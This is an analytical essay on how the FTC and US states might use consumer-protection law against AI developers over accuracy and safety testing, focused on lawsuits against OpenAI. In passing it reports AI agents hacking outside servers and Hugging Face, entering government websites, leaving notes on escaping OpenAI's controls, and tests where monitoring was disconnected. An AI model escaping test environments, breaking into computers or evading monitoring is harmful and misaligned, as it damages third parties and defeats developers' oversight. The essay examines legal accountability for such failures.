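In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a developer may prevent deception by telling users truthfully about a model's aims. But one line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to Reed Smith (2026), the developer would have to disclose its other objectives repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

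The proposal does little to create a duty to test. According to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the proposal concerns deliberate changes, and the FTC accepts that technical errors and hallucinations (false answers a model states confidently) would not automatically break the law. A developer accused of releasing a chatbot with dangerous faults could quote that passage in its defense. The FTC could answer that "not automatically" still allows it to act when errors were foreseeable and cheap to prevent.

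The theory could even raise legal questions about some safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a subtly wrong recipe for a toxin instead of openly refusing. The user then receives an inaccurate answer without being told. Few people would want the FTC to protect the accuracy of that recipe, and a general notice that the model may withhold or alter dangerous information would probably be enough disclosure. But the example shows that safety and accuracy can conflict, and a final statement should address this directly.

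### Does the First Amendment stand in the way?

Keith Fentonmiller criticized the proposal on Techdirt in July 2026. He complained that the FTC had not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer, but his main objection was constitutional. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as protected editorial discretion. Fentonmiller argued that a developer makes the same kind of choice when it shapes a model's answers, which the FTC calls "steering."

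He gave the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and claims to tell the truth. Its users might not know how to reconcile the two claims, so the FTC could find the disclosure inadequate and charge the company with false advertising for giving religious answers. Newspapers and television channels also promise accuracy, but in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said that evaluating news content was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency".

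Fentonmiller's comparison with games and platforms is weaker than he suggests, because a video game's makers write its scenes, while a language model produces sentences that no employee has chosen or seen. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in her *Moody* concurrence that handing decisions to an AI system might weaken a platform's claim to protection. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech.

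However, his objection is strongest in the cases the FTC's proposal targets. When employees decide that a model should favor a religious or political outlook, they are making an expressive choice, even if the model writes the sentences. The FTC's best reply is that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that the FTC would be punishing the advertising, not the outlook. This reply works well when a chatbot recommends running shoes because their maker secretly paid for the recommendation, but badly when the FTC must first decide which answer to a political question is accurate.

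Whether the First Amendment limits a duty to test depends on the test. Checking that a hacking agent cannot reach the internet has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Breaking into a computer is conduct, even though the agent does it by writing code, so the First Amendment should not prevent the FTC from ordering a developer to isolate its test environments.

It is less clear whether developers could be required to test a chatbot's medical answers. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty could discourage people from sharing ideas. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools and other courts had treated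 as products. It suggested that software that fails to do what its designer intended might also be treated as a product. A developer would compare its chatbot to the encyclopedia. That comparison fits a chatbot that discusses history better than one sold for checking whether medicines mix safely, which looks more like a chart.

The FTC would face the most serious objection if it required tests for political bias or offensive opinions, because it would be choosing which views count as defects. Forcing a company to publish its test results could also be a problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An order to keep test records and show them to the FTC confidentially would be easier to defend.

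The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, warned of a conflict with the First Amendment in his January 2025 dissent over Snap's chatbot, which makes his support for the accuracy proposal eighteen months later harder to explain. An investigation into whether AI agents broke into other people's computers does not raise the same First Amendment problem.

### Can the FTC act independently?

For 90 years the law let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The reason given in their letters was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*,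 holding that the restriction was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the restriction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

A president can now dismiss a commissioner for suing a favored company, or for refusing to sue an unpopular one. The firings also removed the commissioners most likely to object in public. When Ferguson and Holyoak were in the minority in 2024, their dissents in the Rytr case showed outsiders its weaknesses. The law limits each party to three of the five seats, but a president can avoid having any opposition on the commission by leaving the other seats empty.

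Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a new body that deals with AI safety. In early October, the force responded to what Curi quotes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. Days later, the FTC sent Anthropic its demand.

An official may both advise the president and investigate a company, but a commissioner who seems to have prejudged a case may be barred from deciding it. In 1970 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. If Ferguson publicly accused Anthropic of fraud before the commissioners heard a case against it, the company could cite that decision to demand that he step aside. If only two commissioners were voting, as in July,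 that would leave one to decide the case. The FTC could avoid this problem by suing in federal court, where a judge would hear the evidence.

Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm that warning. The FTC sent the testimony demands on the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering, and Anthropic was the only recipient it named. But a company has an interest in describing scrutiny as unfair, and Anthropic had also disclosed several break-ins and the misuse of government websites. OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and an FTC spokesperson said people at other companies had to testify too. The evidence of unequal treatment would be much stronger if the FTC never questioned Meta, which has also disclosed a break-in.

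Critics have more evidence from the FTC's conduct outside AI. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that the agency had sued a transgender health nonprofit one month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Masnick fiercely opposes the administration, but the two court rulings do not depend on his opinion. They also show that a company can challenge a demand if it has evidence of retaliation for something it said.

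In a speech to car dealers before the AI investigation, Ferguson said that law should guide the FTC's enforcement, not "personal ideology" or politics. His record partly supports him, since he has been suspicious of both overregulation and the AI industry. Walker reports that Ferguson complained that leading firms were frightening the public to obtain a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Curi notes that Ferguson has also said unsafe AI systems should not be released. Both views fit a policy of enforcing existing law without creating new licenses, as does his narrow reading of developers' responsibility in Rytr.

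The FTC built its data-security standard over two decades, under presidents of both parties, by bringing similar complaints until companies could predict them. Building a standard for AI testing would take the same patience, but the Rytr order lasted only a year before a new majority withdrew it. Supporters of the *Slaughter* decision would say that officials who exercise the president's power should answer to someone voters can remove. That is a serious argument about democracy, but it does not solve this practical problem.

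Political pressure also matters more in a settlement than at trial. At trial, the FTC would have to prove its claims, whatever its reasons for bringing them. But a developer preparing to sell shares might sign an order just to end the uncertainty, even if the evidence was weak. Other companies could not tell from the order whether its requirements reflected good engineering or the developer's need to settle quickly.

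## Can the states go further under their own laws?

Every state has its own consumer protection law, which its attorney general can enforce without asking the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI under its law in June 2026, and eight more states sued the company on October 14. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among OpenAI's alleged unfair practices.

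### How state laws differ from Section 5

Congress replaced the FTC's 1964 test for unfairness with the three-part injury test, but courts in many states still use the older one. In 2003 the Florida Supreme Court held that a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the word "or", Florida could argue that a rushed release was unethical without proving substantial injury, which the FTC cannot do under Section 45(n).

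Florida's judges may not go that far. A Florida appeals court used the newer injury test in 2014, and state law requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. The attorney general therefore pleaded both tests. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's conduct was immoral, and that it caused substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

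Other states word their laws differently:

| State law | What the state can challenge | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices | $10,000 per willful violation |
| Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Unconscionable, false or deceptive practices | $10,000 per violation, plus $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person |
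| Iowa Consumer Fraud Act | Deceptive practices, and unfair ones that cause substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh | $40,000 per violation |

A state law is not always easier to use than Section 5. Iowa's test for unfairness is almost the same as the FTC's. Arkansas has to show that a practice is "unconscionable" rather than unfair, and courts usually reserve that word for shocking or very one-sided conduct.

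The states have a clearer advantage in penalties. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but all three states can. Florida must show that the violation was willful, which under its law means only that the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted two million users as two million violations, the maximum would be $20 billion. If it counted 50 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $500,000. Under Iowa's law, repeating the same conduct to more than one person does not by itself create separate violations, so Iowa's higher maximum per violation could produce a smaller total.

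Many states also let private individuals sue, which Section 5 does not. A Florida customer who lost money through an unfair practice can sue for the loss. But Florida's law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so a user who was hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice would have to rely on negligence or product liability law. OpenAI could try to use this exclusion against the attorney general too, since much of the complaint is about deaths. Florida could answer that a civil penalty punishes the unfair practice and does not compensate anyone for an injury.

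### What Florida says about testing

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's main example of poor testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that Google planned to release a new model that spring, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and then evaluated GPT-4o for one week, although the model needed months of testing.

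Safety staff asked for more time, but Altman allegedly overruled them. One employee said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The team responsible for checking catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

The complaint uses the alleged lack of testing in four different ways:

- as an unfair practice, because OpenAI offered a dangerous product without testing it adequately;
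- as an unconscionable practice, because users also had to accept OpenAI's terms or go without the product;
- as deception, because OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing";
- as negligence, because OpenAI failed in its duty to take care.

Deception is normally the easiest of these to prove, but it loses much of that advantage here because the disputed statement uses the word "adequate." To prove the statement false, Florida would have to establish how much testing was adequate, which is also the hardest question in the unfairness claim.

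Florida's complaint also cites some more specific statements. Florida alleges that OpenAI's safety framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, but gave the team only 1% or 2%. A court could check both statements against company records. Florida would still have to show that they were likely to mislead consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer allocates computing power.

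Florida took most of its account of the GPT-4o launch from press reports, so it will need witnesses or internal documents to prove it. One week of testing does not by itself prove that the testing was inadequate. In its passage on the launch, Florida does not name a test that OpenAI skipped or a fault that the test would have found.

The complaint connects GPT-4o to several deaths and other tragedies, and it quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But the admission was about an update from April 2025, almost a year after the launch, so longer testing in May 2024 could not have found a fault that the update introduced. Florida would have to show that the original version was also dangerously agreeable, or that OpenAI tested its updates badly too.

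OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised questions of federal law by referring to a federal law on children's privacy. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that on July 10 Florida asked for the case to be sent back, saying that all the state's claims were under Florida law. The case evidently went back, because WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the attorney general filed a new motion with the state court in Highlands County on September 28.

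That motion asks for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). It relies heavily on events after Florida sued. The state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

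### Eight more suits

Fifteen state attorneys general had already responded jointly to the break-in at Hugging Face. On August 3, they wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They also said that the agent had carried out more than 17,000 "attacker actions", and that OpenAI learned its own product was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

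In the letter, the attorneys general also listed earlier warnings, which they took from news reports. An agent had left notes explaining how other agents could escape OpenAI's controls, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. These details would help a state argue that the break-in was foreseeable. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records and to stop any test in which a model was told to attempt advanced hacking until the company could show that it had such tests under control.

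Six of the states behind the letter (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued OpenAI on October 14, along with Arizona and West Virginia. Each state filed in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others.

The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida made nearly the same claim in June. Idaho went furthest, writing that OpenAI's behavior had led to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court will find it much easier to deal with the medical advice than with that claim.

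Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, describes that state's case in more detail. Arkansas relies on its general consumer law and on a law about children's and teenagers' privacy. It wants the maximum penalties, refunds for users, and damages. It also wants the court to:

- stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work;
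- forbid models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values.

A court could turn the first request into a workable order by naming the monitors and saying what they had to check. The second request is even vaguer than the order that failed in LabMD, since experts could disagree completely about whether a model shares human values.

The pause could also leave OpenAI knowing less about a model it had already built, because developers have to test a model's hacking ability to learn what safeguards it needs. Banning only tests with a live internet connection would deal with the main danger while restricting this research much less.

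OpenAI's reply was mostly about teenagers. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for them with stronger protections. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to the company, teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It said about the break-ins that it was reviewing cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

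The new product may help OpenAI argue that an order about children is unnecessary, but the states can still seek penalties on claims about the company's earlier conduct. The states also doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

None of the October reports mentions a ruling on Florida's motion or on the strength of any state's claims.

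### The cases against Meta

The states are using a method they had already used against social media companies. Meta's critics accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive while telling parents the platforms were safe. Nebraska has made a similar claim against TikTok, alleging that the company called a harmful platform "family-friendly" (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Landmark Lawsuit Against TikTok in Nebraska State Court*).

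Coverage of the OpenAI suits often cites two large figures from the Meta cases. The first, $942 million, comes from New Mexico alone and combines two awards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Newsroom America article based on reporting by Platformer. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, after the state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief.

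New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per willful violation, so the $375 million represents at least 75,000 violations. Modest penalties can therefore add up to a very large total when a company makes the same claim to many people.

The second figure, $18 billion, is the most that Meta could pay under a settlement it reached in August 2026. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Unlike the New Mexico award, the settlement did not follow a verdict against the company, so it is weaker evidence of what the states could have proved.

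The New Mexico verdict against Meta is the better guide to how a jury might treat OpenAI, but mainly on deception. Jurors could understand the claim that Meta had said one thing in public and known another. A state could make a similar claim against OpenAI if it found a company document warning of a danger that OpenAI had publicly denied. The verdict gives little help with whether one week of testing was enough, which is a technical question.

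### OpenAI's likely defenses

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also overrides state laws that conflict with this rule. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, for example, the victim generally cannot sue Meta for publishing it.

Section 230 is a weak defense for ChatGPT because the model generates its own answers. The law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information at issue. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. When Character.AI's developer asked a federal judge to dismiss a case over a teenager's death, it did not rely on Section 230 and argued instead that its chatbot's output was speech. OpenAI would have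 a better argument if ChatGPT had only quoted a dangerous passage from someone else's website.

The Meta litigation also shows why states like to plead deception. In October 2024 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 blocked parts of the states' unfairness claims over features of Meta's platforms, but she let their deception claims go ahead. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that someone else provided, and a company's statements about its own safety, such as OpenAI's claims about testing, are its own words.

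OpenAI will probably also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, but that defense is weaker against a claim that the company lied about its own testing.

Causation is likely to be harder for the states. OpenAI could argue that people who harmed themselves were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. That argument matters most if a state seeks damages for particular injuries, since the state would have to connect each injury to something OpenAI did. It matters less for deception penalties, because Florida's test, for instance, is whether a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A state could lose its claim for damages and still collect penalties.

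### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state law, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A compromise version would have exempted general laws against unfair or deceptive practices unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Developers would no doubt have argued that a $20 billion penalty did so.

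President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which also led to the FTC's proposed statement on accuracy, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force would also find it easier to challenge a law written specifically for AI developers, such as SB 53 or the RAISE Act, than a consumer law that applies equally to car dealers and hotels.

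The order said the proposed bill should not override state child-safety laws. If Congress followed that advice, the states could probably keep their claims about teenagers, but they might lose the power to restrict how OpenAI tests its agents. A broad override would also be politically complicated, because it would stop cases brought by members of the president's own party. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans.

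### One standard or several?

The eight October suits and Florida's are in nine different state court systems, and no single appeals court can make their rulings consistent, except on questions of federal law. One judge might decide that testing for only a week was unfair, and another might dismiss the same claim. Juries could make the result even less clear. Other developers would learn from a $300 million verdict against OpenAI that testing failures can be expensive, but not which tests they should run.

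Orders from different states would not necessarily conflict. If Florida required two weeks of outside testing before a release and Arkansas required four, OpenAI could satisfy both by testing for four weeks. It would probably do so before releasing a model anywhere, because building a separate model for each state makes little sense. The strictest state's requirement would then apply in practice across the country.

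Two states' demands would conflict if one required what the other prohibited. Arkansas, for example, complains that OpenAI keeps children's data for too long. If another state ordered the company to keep teenagers' conversations for years so that outside monitors could study dangerous answers, OpenAI might not be able to satisfy both states.

A state also has limited power over what happens in other states. In 1996 the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million punitive damages award against BMW, partly because Alabama could not punish the company for sales made lawfully in other states. OpenAI could use that reasoning against an Arkansas order stopping tests in California. Arkansas would reply that an escaped agent can break into a computer in Arkansas from anywhere. That is a good reason to require that tests be isolated, but a weaker reason to stop every advanced test.

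A joint settlement is the most likely way for the states to produce a common standard. They cooperated on the August letter, and 42 states led by New York are investigating OpenAI over safety and privacy, according to the Newsroom America article. California has also sued the company over its testing and monitoring. If most of these states settled together, they could agree on a single set of tests, group of outside assessors and reporting schedule, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to accept one set of rules.

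Such a settlement would bind only OpenAI, although the company would want its competitors to face the same costs. After its own settlement, Meta quickly urged other companies to adopt similar measures. The larger risk is that the states would bargain mainly over protections for teenagers, because teenagers are the most sympathetic victims and the states have a recent example to copy. Age checks and parental controls would be easy to agree on, but they would not stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment.
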